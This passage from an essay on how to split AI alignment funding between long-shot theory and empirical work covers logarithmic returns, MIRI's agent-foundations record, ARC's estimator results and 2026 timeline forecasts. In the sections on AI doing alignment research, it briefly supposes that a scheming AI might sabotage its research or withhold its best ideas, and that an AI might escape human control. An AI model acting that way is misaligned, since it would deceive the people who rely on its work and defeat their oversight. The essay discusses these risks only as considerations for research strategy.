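| b (empirical work) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Theory's share, a/(a + b) | About 2% | About 26% |

The enthusiast and the sceptic differ by at most a factor of 2.5 on each of the three estimates for theory, but these differences multiply. Even the enthusiast thinks that a 10% increase in empirical effort would do almost three times as much good as a 10% increase in theory. Theory still gets a quarter of the total because the field is so small that a 10% increase takes very few people.

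These are average shares, and the same beliefs imply very different advice about the next hire. If 14 of the field's 620 researchers are theorists, as in McAleese's count, the sceptic is almost indifferent between one more theorist and one more empirical researcher. The enthusiast thinks the theorist would be worth about 15 times as much, and would want roughly the next 200 hires to be theorists, which would bring theorists to 26% of the field.

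This result depends on diminishing returns. If returns were constant, the total benefit would be a·x + b·(1 − x), and the best plan would put everyone on whichever side had the larger coefficient. For both people that side is empirical work, so even the enthusiast would put no one on theory.

### Are returns really logarithmic?

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues for logarithmic returns in a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts with a single problem that people solve completely once they have done a certain amount of work, and not at all before then. If they can't guess even the order of magnitude of that amount, he suggests spreading their probability evenly across the orders of magnitude that seem plausible. Suppose a theory of safe training would take somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years (an invented range). The chance of having succeeded after z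 researcher-years is then:

ln(z/100) / ln(100,000/100)

Each doubling within the range adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success.

Cotton-Barratt's second argument applies to whole fields, which contain many separate problems. Suppose the problems' difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and the harder ones are no more valuable than the easier ones. If researchers solve the easy ones first, each further batch of similar value will take ten times the resources of the last. Some history fits this pattern. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the US have followed a similar pattern, though there may be other reasons for that.

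The second argument doesn't fit long-shot theory well. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than all the rest, and warns that the rule can fail if the benefits of solving problems depend on their difficulty. A complete theory of how to align a superintelligence could be worth more than every partial result before it, and would also be among the hardest to find. The single-problem argument fits better, but under it a funder could be right to expect logarithmic returns and still see no benefit for decades.

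The rule also tends to fail at the very beginning of a field, which could matter a lot for alignment because it is a young field. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found returns closer to the square root of effort in young fields, though it counted first-rate contributors rather than discoveries. With square-root returns on both sides, the best share becomes a²/(a² + b²). The sceptic's share for theory then drops from 2% to 0.06%, and the enthusiast's from 26% to 11%.

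Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the formula always assigns some effort to theory, however poor its prospects. But theory might need a minimum number of people to have any chance of success. Someone who thinks that minimum is 50 should fund at least 50 theorists or none, since funding ten would be a waste. The formula also adds the two benefits as if they were independent, which is wrong if experimenters can use a theorem to decide where to look.

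*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that, under logarithmic returns, the problems people analyse differ in tractability by only a factor of 100 to 1,000. If theory were as important as empirical work but 100 times less tractable, the formula would give it a 1% share. Someone who wants a share far below that must think theory is also less important, or that returns diminish more slowly.

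### What MIRI's theorists produced

MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013, and much of its agenda was about what it called highly reliable agent designs. According to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, the aim was to learn how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers".

MIRI's most celebrated result is logical induction, from 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such a reasoner would know whether the trillionth digit of π is even, since arithmetic settles the question. A person who hasn't done the calculation would say 50%, but standard theory doesn't explain why that is a sensible answer. MIRI described logical induction as a method of assigning reasonable probabilities to conjectures in a way that "outpaces deduction".

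The method resembles a betting market. Every mathematical statement has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A ticket pays 1 if the statement turns out to be provable and nothing if it is false, while a slow but reliable program works through proofs one at a time. The prices are good enough if no fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose the market kept pricing statements of the form "this digit of π is even" at 0.7 when only half were true. A simple strategy of selling those tickets would make money forever, so a market that meets the standard must eventually move the price to 0.5.

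MIRI's researchers proved that a computer program can set prices that meet this standard. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and the program is far too slow for practical use. The result improved people's understanding of what good reasoning is, but it didn't give developers a tool for aligning an AI.

Outside judgements of MIRI's wider output were less favourable. For its 2016 grant to MIRI, which had spent $1.65 million in 2015, Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight academics read the papers, and a staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that the five results together were comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

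There are several reasons not to treat this as a measure of how much theory achieves. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. Logical induction was one of the five results, but MIRI hadn't yet written it up, so none of the academics saw it. An outside review of logical induction made Open Philanthropy more hopeful the following year. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers with little time would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, a donor can't learn much from such a review, because good and bad research would get the same result.

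The reviewers also doubted the research's relevance. Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that scenario looks much more likely than it did in 2016. More impressive theorems wouldn't have resolved this doubt, which lowers the estimated chance that MIRI's kind of theory is necessary or arrives in time.

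### Why MIRI stopped

Agent foundations had stopped being MIRI's main focus long before the team left. From 2017 to 2020, the institute prioritized new research directions that involved much more engineering. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Soares's verdict at the end of that period that the push on these new directions had "largely failed". Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale.

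In June 2024 MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. It said this was because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. A commenter who appears to work at MIRI wrote under the announcement that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that the commenter was still glad it existed.

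Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month and that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. So the programme was producing less theory even before it closed.

MIRI's leaders were at least as pessimistic about the alternatives to theory, although people often take MIRI's exit as a verdict against theory. Bourgon repeats Soares's complaint that most of the field avoids the core difficulties. He adds that Soares and Yudkowsky don't think humanity should attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would prefer to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to smarter people. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) was warning that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

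In the formula, this lowers both a and b. Halving both doesn't change theory's share of research. The decision is therefore good evidence of how MIRI's leaders compared research with policy, but weak evidence of how they compared theory with experiments.

It isn't obvious that the programme was a mistake, either. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team a "slam dunk at the time", saying that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. This was a personal opinion from someone with a stake in MIRI's reputation. But theory does produce ideas of this sort, and a review of individual papers would probably undervalue them.

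### What the Alignment Research Center has found

The Alignment Research Center's programme on heuristic explanations has the strongest recent results of any long-shot programme. It tries to predict a neural network's behaviour from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In *ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025), a researcher at the center reports the fastest progress since he first worked there as an intern in 2022.

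The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, applies the idea to multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs, which is usually done by running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. The new algorithm instead starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's outputs in turn, tracking averages, spreads and some finer statistics.

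For a network with n units in each layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The new algorithm must be faster if the layers are wide enough, but the theory doesn't determine how wide, so the researchers tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

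The algorithm's advantage over sampling was even greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as sampling, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%.

All these networks had random weights, as a network does before training. The algorithm depends on this randomness, because training can create intricate patterns that its approximations would miss. It also works less well with more layers, and in practice it often takes longer than sampling because nobody has optimised it for real hardware. The researchers compare their result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be keeping the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which they expect to be much harder.

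The Alignment Research Center's 2025 update, also published as *Competing with sampling*, describes progress on trained two-layer networks. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the methods to several classic problems in mathematics and computer science, such as counting the solutions to a random logical puzzle. These extensions suggest the methods are fairly general, but the problems still involve random objects.

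The full plan has several other parts, and most are much less advanced. One of the center's researchers sets them out in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, speaking only for himself:

- **Estimators.** These predict a network's behaviour from its weights, and they are the part with clear successes.
- **Structure.** Researchers must detect patterns as training creates them and pass them to the estimator. They don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and he writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".
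- **Real inputs.** The estimator must handle the questions that people really ask a chatbot, whose distribution nobody can write down. He thinks this has recently become a series of manageable technical questions, though the center has spent little time on them.
- **A target.** The plan needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which he considers its most neglected part.
- **Anomaly detection.** This optional part would catch a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reasons. Nobody has yet turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture.

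If each of the four essential parts had a 50% chance of success and the chances were independent (both assumptions are invented), the plan would have about a 6% chance of success. Even an excellent result that made success on estimators certain would raise this only to 12.5%. Cotton-Barratt similarly points out that when a large question is broken into smaller ones, one of them may contain nearly all the difficulty.

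The programme has also produced problems that other researchers can work on. One of its guiding ideas is the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a network does something that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there must be a structural explanation. The center has turned this idea into a precise conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes studying it on a class of random networks whose outputs are nearly independent of one another, and chooses them for that reason.

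### Two smaller programmes

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has taken longer to reach an experiment. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review covered five results, including her draft on "optimal predictors", which got very mixed reviews. Infra-Bayesianism followed in 2020. It is meant for an agent whose world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right, so the agent considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst one.

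For example, suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a risky one gives 10 if one distribution is correct and 0 if another is. An ordinary Bayesian agent that gives the first distribution a 60% chance expects a reward of 6 from the risky action, so it chooses that one. An infra-Bayesian agent that considers both distributions possible compares the worst cases, 0 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one, and chooses the safe action.

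*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the 2026 comparison, shows that the theory now runs as a working program, which is encouraging. But agents designed for the worst case ought to do better there, so their advantage over classical RL is mainly evidence that the theory works as intended. The result doesn't show whether an AI built this way could compete with today's leading models, or whether it would be safe if it did.

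Wentworth's work on natural abstractions gives a rough idea of how much research time a theorem takes. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) estimates that about two full-time equivalents had been working on the project since August 2019. If that number stayed the same, the 2025 theorem about natural latents came after about 12 researcher-years. That seems like little time for an exact result, but it is a lot if the concepts that matter for safety turn out not to satisfy the theorem's conditions.

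### Does theory fail for lack of feedback?

Sceptics often blame theory's slow progress on a lack of experiments. A theorist can spend years on a definition that turns out to be irrelevant, and a correct proof won't reveal the mistake, because it shows only that the theorem follows from the definition.

The Alignment Research Center's history supports the sceptics surprisingly well. In 2022 the center introduced the basic algorithm behind its 2026 result. The result also depended on later improvements, which the researchers believe they found only because they had made beating random sampling their goal. That goal gave them a number to compare with a rival method, much like a benchmark. This is a single case and the researchers are judging their own work, but their explanation is fairly convincing because the goal changed while the basic idea stayed the same.

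However, the useful feedback came from small random networks and mathematical comparisons of running time, not from language models. Theory may need tests it can clearly fail more than it needs realistic experiments. MIRI's record only partly fits this. Its agent-foundations work had few such tests, but its engineering-heavy programme also failed, by its own leaders' account, so working closer to real software didn't guarantee success.

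Theory can also reveal problems that no experiment on current models would. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that a reader learns nothing from its code beyond what the program does. If a neural network's weights could be scrambled in this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. An interpretability researcher could succeed on a hundred ordinary networks without discovering this problem. Because of this problem, the Alignment Research Center plans to watch structure develop during training.

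Thomas and Eli's overview contains one of the few published estimates from a sceptic. Thomas, who wrote most of it, gave less than a 10% chance that "logic/mathy/decision theory stuff" would be useful for aligning AGI. He was commenting on the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies game theory and decision theory, and he warned that many of his opinions might easily change. Wentworth was mentoring him at the time, so he had some familiarity with theory.

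Even this low estimate doesn't imply a share near zero. Suppose the full 10% is the chance that theory is necessary and arrives in time, and use the invented sceptic's other figures. Then a is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and theory's share is 0.02/0.52, or about 4%, which is more than its present 2.3% share of the field.

### Does measurable work crowd out hard problems?

Defenders of theory reply that clear feedback has a drawback too, because it leads people to work on whatever they can measure. Thomas had this worry about a contest to detect hidden triggers in neural networks. He feared that contestants, trying to win, would choose methods that work now but would fail on AGI. MIRI's complaint that most of the field avoids the core difficulties is a broader version of the same worry.

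The Alignment Research Center's work shows that this can happen within theory too. Its researchers have made the most progress on estimators for random networks, where they can measure success. They have spent very little time on what an AI should be aligned to, and have mostly postponed work on anomaly detection. This may be the right order, since the later parts depend on a good estimator. But if the center spent ten years improving estimators for random networks, its papers could get better every year without bringing the whole plan any closer to completion.

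The reply is therefore a good reason to distrust a long list of measurable successes, but a weaker reason to fund work without them, because choosing a hard problem doesn't ensure progress on it. MIRI's theorists were free for years to work on what they considered the hard problems, and the people who had started the team still lost hope that it would succeed in time.

Beating sampling on random networks is a useful target because the full plan fails without it and because the next target, trained networks, is already clear. If the methods still work only on random networks after several more years, the enthusiast should lower the yield estimate. Halving it from 0.3 to 0.15 would cut theory's share from 26% to about 15%.

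### Trying theoretical ideas on real models

An easier way to improve these estimates is to try theoretical ideas on existing language models, which is roughly what Altair's critic wanted. The theory should help explain how these models complete long tasks, even if, as a theorist may object, they don't have goals in the sense that a future AI will. It should also help explain what would have to change for them to have goals of that more dangerous kind.

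Natural latents would be a good candidate. A researcher could take two language models that make similar predictions and look inside one for a quantity that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell have already proved the theorem, so it would be useful to learn how often its conditions hold, and whether they hold for concepts such as honesty or harm as well as simple physical ones such as temperature.

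Some people at MIRI wanted to move in this direction. In a footnote to Bourgon's strategy update, one staff member disagreed with the turn to policy and called for more empirical researchers. The same person hoped MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

Experiments can also lead researchers back to theory. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work, methods that use a network's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. The team then moved to theory on simpler networks with random weights, and the 2026 results followed. Someone who measured progress only by experiments on realistic models would have seen this move as a step backward.

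Such tests could change a funder's mind in either direction. If a theory described real models well enough that the sceptic doubled theory's expected yield, its share would rise from 2.3% to 4.6%. A successful test would persuade Soares less, because he expects the decisive failures to appear only in much more capable systems. He should give more weight to a failed test, since a general theory of agents ought to apply to agents that already exist.

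## Do short timelines argue for less theory?

Theory comes too late to make an AI safe if developers have already built that AI, and long-shot theory is slow. Infra-Bayesianism took almost six years to get from its first posts to a working program, and MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations largely because they no longer expected significant results in time. Someone who expects AI to replace the best human researchers by the end of next year therefore has a reason to prefer work that produces results sooner.

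The allocation formula gives the size of the effect. Theory's share is a/(a + b), and the chance that theory arrives in time is one of the factors that make up a. Suppose the other factors multiply to 0.1 and empirical work has a weight of 1 (both figures are invented). Theory's share then varies with the chance of enough time:

| Chance of enough time | a | Theory's share | Theorists in a field of 620 |
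|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 1.0% | 6 |
| 24% | 0.024 | 2.3% | 15 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 4.8% | 30 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 7.4% | 46 |

Someone whose estimate of the chance of enough time rises from 10% to 80% should want about seven times as many theorists. But with these weights, even the longest timelines leave more than 90% of the field doing experiments, and even very short ones leave a few people working on theory. Theory's present share, roughly 2.3%, is right under these weights for someone who sees about a one-in-four chance of enough time.

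The table keeps the weight of empirical work at 1, but timelines can change that too. If powerful AI is 20 years away, many of today's experiments may be on systems that will be obsolete by then. Lowering the empirical weight to 0.5 raises theory's share in the last row from 7% to about 14%.

The chance that slow research finishes before powerful AI arrives depends on the late end of a forecast, which the median date doesn't determine. Suppose someone with very short timelines gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving within two years, a 25% chance of arriving in the eight years after that, and a 25% chance of taking longer. There is still a 25% chance that a theory needing ten years will have enough time, and a 50% chance for one needing two years. With the weights above, the ten-year theory would justify a share of 2.4% and the two-year theory 4.8%.

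### How soon do forecasters expect powerful AI?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest published timelines. It forecasts several different events:

- **Automated coder:** a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
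- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The AI Futures Project's timelines shortened during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts shortened slightly again in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added new methods for predicting when AI will take over coding.

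The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November forecasts also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Their main reason was a report by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

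An error of this size is a good reason to change one's mind, but the new forecast is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors in their modelling, and could not settle why their earlier model had failed. Their simpler methods put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several of these use recent data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't check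 the part of the argument that matters most for the next few years.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than forecasters had inferred from tests with clear right answers, and that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI rose far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's tests would predict.

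Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail, while the AI Futures Project's latest change of mind is based mostly on Anthropic. Both could be right about the companies they studied. For a theorist, the fastest company matters more, since it will probably be the first to build an AI that nobody can correct.

Recent history also favours the faster forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that theorists have decades. It is weaker evidence about whether they have ten years, because someone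 can misjudge the next 18 months and still be right that a later obstacle will slow progress.

For theory to help in time, someone has to turn a theorem into a method, and developers have to adopt the method before they train the first system that could escape their control. This deadline doesn't exactly match any of the forecast events. Developers might need the theorem well before a superhuman AI researcher exists. But if the first superhuman AI researchers remain under control, they could finish the theory themselves, and the deadline would be later.

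Even forecasters with short timelines can see a substantial chance of a long wait. In August Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered both figures from his model's output because he thought it was overconfident. In the remaining 20% of cases, theory would have had at least eight more years, and on the invented weights that 20% implies a share of about 2%. His figures are probably lower now, after the November update.

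### The case for some slow work

Toby Ord and Cotton-Barratt worked out much of the reasoning about timing a decade ago, when most people expected AI to take longer to reach roughly human level. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* cites a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of that was 2040.

Ord's main argument was for postponing direct research. He wrote in 2014 that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so a researcher could easily spend ten years on the wrong risk, the wrong part of the right risk, or something others were going to do anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Early effort would do more good if it helped people choose a better direction, improve their skills or bring others into the field.

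This argument seems to count against early theory, but its implications now depend on one's timelines. If AI will be able to do most research by 2028, we are already in the later period for which Ord wanted to save direct research. If it will take until 2045, his advice still applies and would favour training theorists over rushing them to produce theorems.

Ord also argued for starting some research early because of what he called serial depth, meaning that its steps have to be done in order, however many people work on it. Much of long-shot theory is like this. The Alignment Research Center had to find a good estimator for random networks before it could ask how to keep the estimate accurate during training, and hiring ten times as many people last year might not have let it skip a step. Theory that needs a long succession of ideas therefore has to start before the danger is obvious and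 money is plentiful.

However, Ord was least certain about this factor. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he could not tell how the benefit of an early start compared with the downside of working on the wrong problem. MIRI's researchers, for example, started early and completed several steps during a decade of theory, but it is still unclear whether they were working on the right problem.

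Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work for the case where AI arrives soon with work for the case where it arrives later. By "soon" he meant within 20 years, and by "later" the five decades after that. In his first model, the value of extra work on the soon case relative to the later case is the product of three ratios. He asked colleagues to estimate them, and their median answers were:

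- The soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later case.
- Extra work on the soon case was 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what it would need.
- The later case would eventually receive ten times as much work, which makes one more unit of work on it less important.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was much less likely. His second model assumes that any work on a problem attracts more work in proportion, as when early researchers recruit later ones. The model therefore compares how much work each case has already received, not how much it will receive in total. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought that the later case had received three times as much work so far, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on the soon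 case.

Cotton-Barratt did not take either number literally. He concluded only that neither case should be ignored, and suggested a portfolio of separate efforts instead of one strategy for both. An unusually good opportunity in one case could easily be better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also leaned slightly towards more work on the soon case.

Many of his inputs have since changed. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI is three times as likely to arrive by the end of 2031 as after it. Suppose they also think the early case has already received ten times as much alignment work as the late case (both figures are invented). The second model then gives 3 × 1/10 = 0.3, so extra work for the late case is more than three times as valuable as extra work for the early case. But if this person keeps the old answers for relevance and eventual effort, the first model gives 3 × 1.5 × 10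 = 45, so extra work for the early case is 45 times as valuable.

Two people with the same timelines can reach very different answers, depending on whether they expect theory done now to help the field grow or to be made insignificant by far more work done later. Theorists who draw economists and mathematicians into alignment, as the Alignment Project did, have some claim to be helping the field grow. If a lone researcher's results attract nobody, later work is likely to make them insignificant.

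In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord still recommends a balanced portfolio of approaches and argues that people should spread their expectations about AI timelines over many years. He agrees that work for short timelines has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected. Such work may well be neglected in the world at large, but it is harder to see how it is neglected among alignment researchers, because so few of them work on long-shot theory.

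### Could AI do the theory later?

If AI can soon replace human researchers, it might also do the theory that people don't have time for. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers should first aim for AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after the "minimum viable product" that software companies release first. He argues that building such an AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence alone could also build this AI first and then work much faster with its help. That help might also let people succeed where they would have failed alone.

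The plan depends on people being able to tell good research from bad. They can test the predictions of empirical alignment research, but they can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith considers this a "comparatively underpowered" method, because philosophers and futurists who use it still disagree far more than physicists do.

This can cause trouble even if the AI isn't hostile. It might produce a theory that appeals to readers because it fits their existing views, or one so unfamiliar that nobody knows how to evaluate it. When human colleagues write something hard to judge, readers can often assume they were trying to get it right. Readers have less reason to assume this about an AI, and a scheming AI might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas.

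Experiments using AI agents as researchers have so far gone well where results are easiest to check. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, got a score for every training method they tried. Their success is strong evidence that AI can do some alignment research, but weak evidence that it can do agent foundations, where no program can score an agent's definition of a goal.

Mathematics lies in between, and AI may already be very good at it. In *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026, Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. He writes that the proof was first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Because the result is extraordinary and this report is second-hand, mathematicians should confirm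 it before anyone makes plans that depend on it.

If the report is right, it shows how far formal checking can extend AI research, since no person could read 17.4 million lines. But the Riemann hypothesis has had an exact statement since 1859, so nobody had to work out what to prove, whereas alignment theorists mostly lack exact statements to prove.

In his interview with Wiblin, Ord makes a related distinction between two sources of progress: hill climbing, a long series of small improvements that each raise some measure of success, and rare creative ideas, such as the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. Current models may be able to hill climb, but he thinks they have not yet shown that they can produce one of these ideas. Long-shot theory probably needs a few such ideas. If he is right, AI will speed up experiments and proofs well before it can replace the people who decide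 what a theory of alignment should be about.

Carlsmith is less sure that conceptual work will lag. In 2025 he found AI decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and he points out that conceptual researchers don't have to wait for slow experiments. He worries more about whether people could recognize good conceptual work than about whether AI could produce it.

### Wait for the AI, or prepare for it?

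Some people conclude that theory should wait, because AI labour looks very cheap. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding the cost of training the models, while a theorist on $150,000 a year costs about $75 an hour. If an AI could do a year of human theory in a week in 2028, they argue, there is little reason to pay a person to do it in 2026.

The order of work is a better argument for delaying theory than the price. Before anyone can rely on AI researchers, people have to learn how to supervise them and detect scheming. Most of that work is empirical, and AI that nobody trusts yet can't safely do all of it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can reach an alignment MVP without major new conceptual advances, although he expects that a safe superintelligence will need more conceptual work. Automated experimenters could then test, on a huge scale, ways of supervising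 conceptual research. On this view, someone with short timelines should put people on experiments now and leave most of the theory to the AI that those experiments make trustworthy.

Cheap AI labour also reduces the value of today's experiments, however. With logarithmic returns, an extra year of work on a problem is worth less the more work the problem will eventually receive. Consider someone who gives theory a weight of 0.02 and empirical work a weight of 1, and suppose AI will later supply the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-years of experiments but only 100 of theory that people can trust. An extra human year is then worth 0.02/100 = 0.0002 on theory and 1/10,000 = 0.0001 on experiments, so theory is the better use of it. If AI could supply 10,000 trustworthy years of both, human theory would be worth only a fiftieth as much as human experiments. (All these figures are invented, and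 they leave out the experiments needed to make the AI trustworthy in the first place.)

The case for doing theory now therefore depends on whether people will be able to use the theory that AIs produce. That will require clear problems and people who can judge the answers, and both take time to develop. Carlsmith lists a shortage of data among the reasons automation might fail, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good research to train on and few experts to give feedback. This shortage is worst in long-shot theory.

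AI can help people judge research, for instance by breaking a question into smaller parts or arguing each side of it, but Carlsmith doubts that this can fully replace expertise. He imagines a large team of ordinary online workers assessing a new piece of string theory. Dividing the task among them and letting them listen to AI debates would probably not be enough. A company that had let agent foundations research disappear could be similarly unable to judge a theory of agency that an AI offered it.

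The Alignment Research Center's goal of beating random sampling is one example of useful preparation, since an AI could now test thousands of algorithms against it. Africa argues that formalisation is becoming the scarce skill, which supports the same kind of work. A theorist who spends two years turning one vague question about goals into a conjecture that an AI could prove or refute may achieve more than one who spends them on a proof.

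Preparing seems wiser than waiting, mainly because preparing unnecessarily would do less harm than failing to prepare. If AI theorists need no human help, the field will have wasted a few dozen people's time. If they do need it and nobody is left who understands the subject, even an excellent answer might go unused. But this argument justifies only a limited number of theorists, since a few good problems can keep many AI agents busy. It also doesn't justify a programme that expects people to finish the whole theory by hand in 15 years, and anyone with short timelines should be reluctant to start one.

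### If development slows down

The AI Futures Project decided in August that all its forecasts would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, but funders have to allow for the possibility that governments or companies will slow development down. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Carlsmith also thinks restraint is extremely important but worries that a long global pause would be hard to achieve.

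Even a modest chance of a slowdown can matter more to theory than a year's difference in the forecasts. Suppose there is a 30% chance that development slows, and theory has a 10% chance of having enough time at full speed and an 80% chance with a slowdown. The overall chance of enough time is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%. With the weights from the start of this section, theory's share rises from 1% to 3%.

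The timing of the slowdown would also matter. Theorists would gain time either way, but they would have AI's help only if the slowdown came after AI had become a capable and trustworthy research assistant. If it came earlier, the long sequence of dependent steps in their work would be a stronger reason to have started already.

Some people believe that no alignment method, theoretical or empirical, will work without a slowdown. They should ignore the full-speed case when they divide up research, because nothing they fund would help there. Theory's weight is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 and empirical work's is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which gives theory about 7%, the same share as in the last row of the table, where the chance of enough time was 80%. Someone can therefore expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 if nobody intervenes, and still divide research as if theorists will probably have the time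 they need.

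## Is theory a good hedge against a change of architecture?

Even when theorists have enough time, experimenters usually learn faster. But nearly all the experiments are on language models, and the first AI that could escape human control might have a different architecture. Findings about language models could then lose much of their value, while a general theory of agents might remain more useful. Some people therefore support theory as a hedge, because it would be valuable if this less likely case came about.

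### What the hedge is worth

The size of the hedge depends on three quantities:

- **p** is the chance that something different replaces today's kind of language model before AI becomes dangerous.
- **s** is the part of theory's value that would survive this shift.
- **e** is the part of the empirical work's value that would survive it.

Suppose that, without a shift, one more year of theory is worth as much as one more year of experiments, and call that value 1. After a shift, the two are worth s and e. The expected value of the year of theory is then (1 − p) + p·s, and that of the year of experiments is (1 − p) + p·e. Subtracting one from the other gives theory's advantage:

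p × (s − e)

Two people can agree about the future of language models and still disagree about theory. To use invented figures, if one person thinks that p = 0.3, s = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the advantage is 0.24. If the other agrees about p but thinks that s = 0.5 and e = 0.3, the advantage is only 0.06.

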